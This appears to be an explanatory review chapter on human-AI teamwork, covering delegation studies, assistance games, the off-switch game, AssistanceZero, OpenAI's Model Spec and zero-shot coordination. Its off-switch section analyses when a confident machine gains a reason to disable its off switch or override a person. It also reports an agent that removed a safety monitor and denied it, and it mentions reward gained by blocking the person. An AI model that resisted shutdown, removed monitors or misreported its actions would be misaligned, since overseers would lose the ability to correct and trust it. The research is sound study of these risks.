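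The quiz players probably had an easier choice than the doctors. In about half of cases they either had no answer or had little confidence in theirs, and they then took an AI's answer 96 per cent of the time. People can also recognise an answer they couldn't recall. The organisers had asked for questions that would challenge people and AI in different ways, which would have reduced shared errors.

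The AI teammates' confidence scores were little help. Players who relied on them to choose between conflicting answers were right 52 per cent of the time. Different people had built the 16 systems, so a score of 90 per cent from one did not mean the same as 90 per cent from another.

Agreement could also mislead players. When an AI had the right answer, players who were wrong stuck to theirs in only 3.9 per cent of cases. But if one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one, they stuck to it in 64.5 per cent of cases (20 out of 31).

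The teams seemed to learn which AI to trust. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which players picked the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the rounds, although the questions also changed each round.

### Handing over before seeing the answer

Sometimes people have to decide whether to trust a machine before they know what it will do. In another part of the quiz, a moderator read out clues and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. Interrupting with a wrong answer lost points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game.

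Gor and colleagues estimate that muting the AI earned points for eight of the nine teams. Together, the eight got 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9 per cent of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73 per cent came too late, often after the AI had already lost points.

In the study by Nargund and colleagues, chess players made a similar choice every turn when they played hand and brain with Maia. They switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves.

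In interviews, players said they let Maia name the piece when they had too many options, and named it themselves to limit the damage Maia could do. One player gave Maia an obvious choice to test whether it would detect a piece in danger.

Moves after a switch were worse, with an average loss of 0.79 pawns, compared with 0.60 when players kept their role. After allowing for differences between players, the estimated loss was 29 per cent higher. Switching may not have caused this, since people may switch when they are already confused. Players looked around the board more before switching, which fits this explanation. The researchers found no significant difference in how critical the positions were before the choice, but a position can confuse a particular player without being critical.

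*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports a 2026 experiment in which people delegated more often when they believed the AI was accurate and less often when they were confident in their own judgement. Their belief about the AI had the larger effect. People ought to make roughly this comparison between the AI's ability and their own, but how well it works depends on whether their beliefs are correct.

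Being comfortable delegating to AI doesn't guarantee a good result. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI felt much more confident in the finished work (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid than that of other participants.

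## Learning what the person wants

In chess, both teammates know they are trying to win, but an assistant that plans a trip or writes a program first has to work out what its user wants. People rarely state this in full, and they may only notice what they left out when they see the result.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the assistance game formally, under the name in the paper's title. A person and a machine act in the same world. The game consists of

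- the possible states of the world, s
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward R(s, person's action, machine's action; θ), where θ stands for what the person wants
- starting probabilities for s and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

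Only the person knows θ, but both players receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on.

The machine's beliefs are the probabilities it gives to the possible values of θ. After each thing the person does, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × P(person's action | s, θ)

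The last factor is a model of human behaviour, like Maia, but takes a goal as input instead of a rating. Suppose a kitchen robot initially assigns equal probability to its owner wanting coffee or tea. People who want coffee open the top cupboard 80 per cent of the time, and people who want tea do so 20 per cent of the time. If the owner opens the top cupboard, the robot's probability for coffee rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

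Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally using only the current state, the machine's current beliefs and, for the person, θ. The machine doesn't have to remember how it formed those beliefs. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games where partners know different things, though it is still hard when there are many possible goals.

### Watching, asking and teaching

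The machine asks questions or waits when that raises the expected reward, not because the rules of the game require it. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to the owner and the wrong one −1. If the robot makes a drink immediately, the expected reward is 0. If it first watches which cupboard the owner opens, it will be right 80 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it asks, it will always be right, but the question takes some of the owner's attention. Asking is better than watching only if this lowers the reward by less than 0.4, assuming that waiting doesn't lower it.

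*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to conversational assistants, which have to decide whether a request is clear enough to act on. In the experiments, a language model simulates the user. The assistant relies on a different model of the user, because a real assistant would not have a perfect model of its user.

The person also has a reason to behave differently when a machine is learning from them. In earlier research on inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers someone's goal by assuming that they pursue it as efficiently as possible. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A good teacher would also point out where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long.

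Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot infers | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items |
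|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is somewhere below 0.5 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 |

Someone working alone would do best to make two staples. Making one paperclip and one staple instead loses the person 0.02 but gains 4.1, because it leads the robot to make a better choice.

The researchers then simulated a robot that learned which parts of a map were valuable by watching someone steer across it. For 500 randomly chosen goals, they compared demonstrations that collected the most reward with demonstrations designed to teach. The demonstrator collecting the most reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The demonstrator who was teaching visited several good areas, which led the robot to better decisions.

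Both demonstrators were programs, and real people may not teach as well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the person's best action generally depends on the robot's beliefs as well as on the goal. A perfect teacher would have to track everything the robot had inferred so far.

### How this differs from imitation and human ratings

An autocomplete tool for programmers imitates the programmer by predicting what they will type next and offering to type it. This saves effort, but a good partner often does something the user would not have done, such as digging the foundations while the user builds a wall.

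Chatbot developers usually include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in training. People compare or rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the chatbot to produce responses with high predicted ratings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes two main criticisms of this method. First, a response that only looks helpful can fool raters, so training can reward it. Second, because raters usually judge one response at a time, a confident guess may score better than a question that would have led to a better answer later.

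In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person's goal is met, so a machine gains nothing by making a bad result look good. This holds in the mathematics, but developers, like the machine, can't observe θ, so they need some measure of success to train a real assistant, and the machine could learn to exploit that measure too. The second criticism applies less to methods that reward a whole conversation.

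### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether a machine would let someone switch it off. Many objectives give a machine a reason to resist, because it can't achieve them once it is off. In the game, the machine is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

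Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the machine waits and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does better by leaving the switch alone, because the person presses it only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

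Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if e, the person's error rate, is below 0.4. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5, but if they err half the time, it is worth only 1 and the machine should act without waiting.

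The result depends on the switch providing information about whether the action is good. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, because lightning would stop good and bad actions equally often. A machine that was sure of its objective would treat a person's decision much like the lightning. If it took the action to be worth exactly 2, any chance of the person stopping it would only lower the expected value, so it would have a reason to disable the switch.

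Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the probability that the person allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the person misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45 per cent of the time. Such a person is worth waiting for on big decisions but not on trivial ones, if the machine already has a fair idea of what to do.

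Sometimes a machine should not defer at all. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car has a clear task, and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up to building houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Each position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid can hold one of ten block types (counting air), and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

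The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. The resulting assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training most block placements are wrong, and the reward also depends on what the person does, so PPO had trouble detecting which of the assistant's actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks improved the results slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

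Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program on which Leela is based. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant doesn't know which blocks are correct or what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to produce four outputs from the history of the game so far:

- a policy, which suggests actions for the assistant
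- a value, which estimates the future reward
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

During the search, the program tries an action for the assistant, draws a likely action for the person from the fourth output, and estimates the reward from the third output. If a position has a 70 per cent chance of being wood in the finished house, placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance is only 40 per cent, the expected reward is −0.2, so it is better for the assistant to wait and watch. After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy towards the actions the search favoured and the other outputs towards what happened in the games.

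The training also needed a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included help from an experienced player, and compared several models' predictions with these recordings. The table uses the same kind of loss as Maia's training, so lower values mean better predictions.

| Model of the person | Loss when building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
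|---|---|---|
| Ideal builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Ideal builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behavioural clone with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The ideal builders were far too fast and predicted people badly. The clone predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Adding search to the clone brought its speed close to real people's, and the researchers used this version to train their final assistant.

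The researchers compared the assistant with two others that learned by imitation, testing all three with the simulated person. The first, which resembles autocomplete, learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint and acted when it was confident. The second started from the first and then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. This training is called supervised fine-tuning and usually comes before RLHF.

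| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. The participants didn't know which helper was which. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

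This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than before, but weaker evidence that they beat the usual way of training assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, whereas chatbots learn from far more examples. The participants also had a complete blueprint in front of them, while someone who asks a chatbot for help with a business plan may still be working out what they want.

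The researchers outline how to apply the method to language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the user never sees, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed.

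*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) guarantees how close a person and an assistant will come to the best possible teamwork, which AssistanceZero does not. The guarantee applies to a simpler setting in which the two interact many times. The person sees the state of the world, and the assistant sees only what the person does. If both follow the researchers' algorithms, their average reward eventually reaches at least about 63 per cent of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. Halving the remaining shortfall from that level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. The researchers also proved that, under standard assumptions about computing, no practical algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game. Games with a lot of structure may allow better results, and house-building probably does.

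### When the model of the person is wrong

Everything the machine infers depends on its model of how people act. In the off-switch example, if the person errs 10 per cent of the time but the machine assumes 50 per cent, it will act without waiting and earn 2 on average instead of 5. If it makes the opposite mistake and trusts someone who is only guessing, it earns 1 instead of 2.

Systematic mistakes, like the blunders that Maia can predict, are a harder problem than random ones because a machine can interpret them as preferences and then help the person make them.

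One approach is to learn a model of people from data. In the Minecraft study, assistants trained with ideal builders did worst when paired with other models of people, and those trained with the more realistic models did best. But the researchers knew which house each person was trying to build, so they could tell a mistake from a choice. Outside such experiments, nobody can supply the true goal. Another approach is to make the machine expect some mistakes. In the map simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot learned most when it assumed the demonstrator was good but not perfect. This assumption keeps the robot from reading too much into a single action, but it doesn't protect against a recurring bias.

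### When the machine becomes certain

As the machine learns, it has less reason to defer. If the action in the off-switch game is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (p − e). Waiting is better only if

e < 1 − p

so the person has to be wrong less often than the machine would be.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
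|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Suppose the machine is 99 per cent sure that its action is right, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. If the person reaches for the off switch, the machine will calculate an 84 per cent chance that the person is wrong.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the machine should override the person if its 99 per cent confidence is accurate, because doing so gives better results on average. A doctor should likewise usually accept a test that is more reliable than their own judgement. The danger is a machine that is confident and wrong, which could happen if its designers left the person's real goal out of the possible values of θ. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so the machine might become certain of the wrong goal and then treat every attempt to stop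 it as an error.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. They found that making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants gives it a stronger reason to defer to the person but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their game, the machine can learn about the goal only from the person. They point out that if it had another source, it might disable the off switch first, find out more, and then decide whether to act.

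These limitations are serious for a safety measure because people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, and the mathematical guarantee assumes they haven't made certain kinds of mistakes. Uncertainty about goals gives a machine a reason to accept correction, but designers would be unwise to rely on it alone.

### When preferences change or conflict

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, meaning that the person wants the same thing throughout the game. Real preferences change, sometimes because of the machine. It is easy to write a model in which θ varies over time, but harder to decide which preferences count. If the machine earns reward for satisfying whatever the person wants at the end, it can gain by steering them towards wants that are easy to satisfy, as in Russell's example of software that makes people's clicks more predictable. If only the original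 preferences count, the machine will hold people to goals they have outgrown. Designers have to choose which preferences count, because the person's behaviour alone does not settle the question.

A machine that serves several people has to deal with conflicts between them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Suppose one option is worth 6 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and another is worth 8 to Ben and nothing to Ann. The robot should choose Ben's option. But if it relied only on what people told it, Ann could claim that hers was worth 10, and the robot would choose it instead. Theorems about voting show that exaggeration and other strategic behaviour are hard to rule out in general.

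Fickinger and colleagues respond by having people show what they want through choices that affect them. Someone who misleads the robot by picking an option they don't like has to live with that option for a while. The researchers also propose a method in which people share control of a system while the robot learns their preferences. This approach reduces the incentive to mislead, but it leaves open why the robot should add up people's rewards and how it should compare a reward of 6 for Ann with a reward of 8 for Ben.

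### How OpenAI specifies intent

AI companies face the same questions with language models, but they answer them mostly in prose. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version is built on five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the other four are avoiding harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and taking care.

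Parts of OpenAI's Model Spec resemble an assistance game. The model should use past conversations and other context as evidence of what someone wants. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should also ask for clarification when needed, and check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

But OpenAI limits what the model may do with its inferences. The Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. In an assistance game, a machine that was confident enough in that prediction could hold the email back. It would send the email only if it had also learned how much the user cares about making their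 own decisions.

OpenAI also restricts what its models should infer about users' wishes, to prevent flattery. A machine that learned only from behaviour might infer from a user's reactions that they want to hear one side of an argument. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because they seem likely to welcome it.

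OpenAI also differs from Fickinger and colleagues in handling conflicts through a chain of command instead of adding up preferences. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. This avoids comparing one person's reward with another's, but it gives OpenAI final authority.

The biggest difference concerns the off switch. Under the Spec, models must support oversight, correction and shutdown, and they should voice any disagreement openly. This requirement does not weaken as the model becomes more certain, so it still applies where the assistance game is least reliable. But the model's objective need not give it a reason to comply, so OpenAI has to instil compliance through training.

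That training is still imperfect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little guidance when the values conflict.

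## Working with an unfamiliar partner

An assistant may know exactly what its user wants and still get in the way, because the two go about the job differently. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to get past. They succeed if both keep left or both keep right, but bump into each other if one keeps left and the other right.

### How self-play produces private conventions

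The corridor is a simple coordination game in which both players receive the same score:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Program keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Program keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a program learns this game by self-play, with a copy of itself as the partner. If the copy keeps left with probability p, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p. When p starts at 0.51, left is slightly better, so training raises p. That makes left better still, and the program ends up always keeping left. Another program that starts at 0.49 ends up always keeping right. Each program scores 1 with its own copy, but they score 0 when paired with each other.

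If many programs learn the game separately, about half will settle on each side, so a random pair will score 0.5 on average. Real tasks contain many such choices. If a pair has to match on ten independent choices, about 1 pair in 1,000 will succeed.

Researchers compare a program's score when paired with a copy of itself (self-play) to its score when paired with separately trained programs (cross-play). Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner that was not part of training.

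The problem is easy to miss in chess, where self-play has produced superhuman programs. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that an opponent's mistake helps the program, but a teammate's unexpected move can ruin its plan. In one of their examples, a program chooses a path that scores 8 if its partner responds well, but only 1 when the partner does something else.

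Chess teammates also take turns, so a player who takes over a game can study the board before moving. Carroll and colleagues wanted a task in which both partners act at once and each has to anticipate the other. Their task has no opponent, so a team can't do well by tricking one.

### Training with a model of human play

They adapted the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. In Coordination Ring, one of five kitchen layouts, the cooks walk round a narrow loop and block each other unless both go the same way, which is the same problem as in the corridor game. In another layout, Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks and neither can make a soup alone.

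Carroll and colleagues compared three agents, or programs that play the game. One learned by self-play, another in a small population of agents that trained together, and the third with a behavioural clone of human players, much as chess researchers use Maia. The researchers recorded about 16 games per layout between pairs of people, built the clone from half of them, and set the rest aside for testing. In most layouts, the third agent started in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone, because agents that trained only with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work.

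Sixty people recruited online then played all five layouts, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored highest in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage over both was statistically significant, but the researchers had removed 41 games, including many in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

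The self-play agent had trouble partly because of its habits. In one layout it used only one of the two pots and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring it kept colliding with people until they gave way. People learned to work around such habits, which may be why the agents' performance differed less with real people than with simulated ones.

This remedy assumes the clone resembles the person. In two layouts, including Forced Coordination, the clone was a very poor model of people, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the agent did worse there.

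### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to prevent private conventions without using human data. Let J(a, b) be the average score when strategies a and b play together. Self-play looks for the strategy π with the highest J(π, π). Other-Play looks for the highest average of

J(π, φ(π))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and the scores unchanged. In the corridor game, φ swaps the partner's left and right half the time. Every strategy then scores 0.5, so Other-Play can't solve that game. It helps when some option doesn't depend on labels.

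Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match about one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-Play shuffles the nine equal levers during training, which makes the tenth the best choice. Two Other-Play agents trained separately will therefore score 0.9.

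Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colour or number, and the team earns up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Agents trained through self-play turn the hints into codes, which can differ from one agent to another. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player, so no particular colour can have a secret meaning.

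| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would not detect the failure. Agents trained with Other-Play still used some codes, such as giving a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

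Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but both agents faced the same decks, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20.

Other-Play assumes that the partner also avoids arbitrary choices and that the designer can list the game's symmetries. It makes no use of conventions that people already share, such as which side of the road to drive on. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that sometimes several incompatible strategies are equally good under Other-Play, so agents need a rule for choosing among them. Adding one solves the formal problem, but the rule is itself the sort of arbitrary agreement that Other-Play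 was supposed to make unnecessary.

People may not like an AI partner that scores well. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that people still considered hand-written, rule-based Hanabi programs better teammates than learned agents, even though the learned agents had slightly overtaken them on points. In a later study of 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings and beat the rule-based programs. Off-belief learning discourages secret codes by making an agent interpret past moves as if a fixed reference player had made them.

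### Training with many partners

Another remedy is to accept that partners have different habits and practise with many of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. It works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they settle on different conventions.
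2. Save each agent at the start of training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners of varying skill.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from the collection.

Because the partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Training with less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones raised the number of soups that the agent and a clone of human players delivered together from 4.7 to 10.6 per game. Using four sets of partners instead of 32 lowered the figure to 8.4, while using 128 gave hardly any improvement over 32.

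Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with different agents. People delivered the most soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a human clone. They did about equally well with the clone-trained agent and with an agent from a population that had trained together, but they clearly preferred the clone-trained agent. One participant noticed that some partners moved around people while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

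The method assumes that the practice partners cover the ways people behave. Partners that all pursue the same reward may differ in their routes and skill but not in their preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which produced a worthless mixture. Practising with many partners therefore doesn't replace learning what a particular person wants.

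Later researchers tried to make the population more varied or to infer the partner's plan during the game. The agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) takes the second approach. With 66 people, it averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for two competing methods, and 48 of them ranked it first.

### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues speculated in 2019 that self-play might work better if an agent had to cope with arbitrary layouts. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent plays only with itself, but in a constantly changing kitchen. The kitchens come from a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ of them.

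The first experiment used a small game in which two players must reach different green squares. If the squares never move, agents trained by self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down". That rule stops working when the squares and starting positions change each time, so the agent has to respond to where its partner is heading. An agent trained with these changes scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in a layout it had never seen, close to the 0.955 that a perfect partner would achieve.

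Eighty people then tried the agents in two difficult Overcooked layouts. The agent trained in many kitchens outscored Fictitious Co-Play even though it had never practised in these two. It scored lower than E3T, an agent trained on these layouts with a method that adds randomness to the partner's actions. Yet people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable than E3T. It also collided with people the least. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that goes along with a person's poor plan may lose points but be more pleasant to work with.

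This approach is only partly right to assume that habits which work in many kitchens, such as getting out of the way, also work with many people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that agents trained this way still formed private conventions. In a game where both players had to reach the same goal, the agents handled new locations well but did worse with new partners.

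Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of variety. They trained several agents by self-play in many kitchens, saved them at different stages, and trained a new agent with all of them. Jha and colleagues had tried something similar with randomised partners, but the average score in simulation fell from 131 to 28. Zhang and colleagues' agent had the extra task of predicting what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner.

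In tests with 73 people, the new agent scored higher than all five alternatives, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It also picked up its partner's skill level during play and adjusted to it, whereas the skill-compatible chess programs had a model of the partner built in before the game. For example, in one situation it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained and likely to bring another. With a weaker partner, it chose the other pot so that the team would finish at least one soup.

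### Whether the kitchens require teamwork

In the cooperative game Overcooked, an agent can earn a high score by doing most of the work itself. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measured how much agents and their human partners, both real and simulated, relied on each other's actions. Leading agents scored well but consistently depended little on their partners, and a higher score didn't necessarily mean better teamwork.

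The layout affects which agents seem like good partners. In Counter Circuit, one of the two layouts that both Jha's and Zhang's groups used with people, a cook can make and deliver soup alone, although passing ingredients across the counter is faster. An agent that only keeps out of the way could therefore seem a good partner there. Some people may want that, but the word "cooperation" suggests more.

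*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) criticises the benchmark for a different reason. It found that most failures happen because agents reach situations they never encountered in training, not because coordination is hard. If so, varied partners and kitchens may help largely by exposing agents to more situations. The paper introduces a new version in which players have different information and chance plays a part. In some layouts, the players have to establish a convention during the game.

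Other researchers now choose kitchens that force people to cooperate. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses layouts such as Forced Coordination, in which solo routines don't earn high scores. *NestRL* (2026) gives each cook access to different ingredients, so the two must agree on a recipe and coordinate their timing.

### Language models as teammates

Language models learn from human writing, so we might expect them to share people's conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he sees the animal. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. If Bob has no idea what the light means, guessing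 from it earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

Most of the models Hayler and colleagues tested were about a year old. Gemini 3 Pro noted that any code would be arbitrary, but still used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read the light as "dog" and called that natural. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall, which was the safe option, about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Two much smaller models chose the safe option, and all the models chose it consistently when given the same written principles for coordination.

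Newer models do far better when they can write and test a program for the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would work with unfamiliar partners. The models could test each program only with copies of itself. Across six OvercookedV2 layouts, the best cross-play scores of earlier methods ranged from 6 to 112. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 130 and 218 when paired with programs from separate runs of the same model. Some programs took on complementary roles or formed conventions during the game, which researchers had expected to require new training algorithms.

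These results show that private conventions are not inevitable, but separate runs of one model may share habits that people lack. Performance can also depend heavily on the partner. In *GPTNT* (2026), one model defuses a bomb while another gives instructions, and success ranged from 6.4 to 40.9 per cent across pairings. As the defuser, Claude Sonnet succeeded 39.1 per cent of the time when a copy of itself gave the instructions, but 20.9 to 32.7 per cent of the time with most other models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) also found that models making progress on the basic task did not always sustain coordination.

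People often avoid the problem by agreeing on conventions beforehand, as experienced Hanabi players do. Chirra and colleagues had models turn a written description of one such set of conventions into working programs. When paired with a bot that follows the same conventions, these programs played better than earlier methods. The researchers then trained an agent by self-play while steering it towards the moves those programs would make. This agent got the best results both with that bot and with bots trained on human games.

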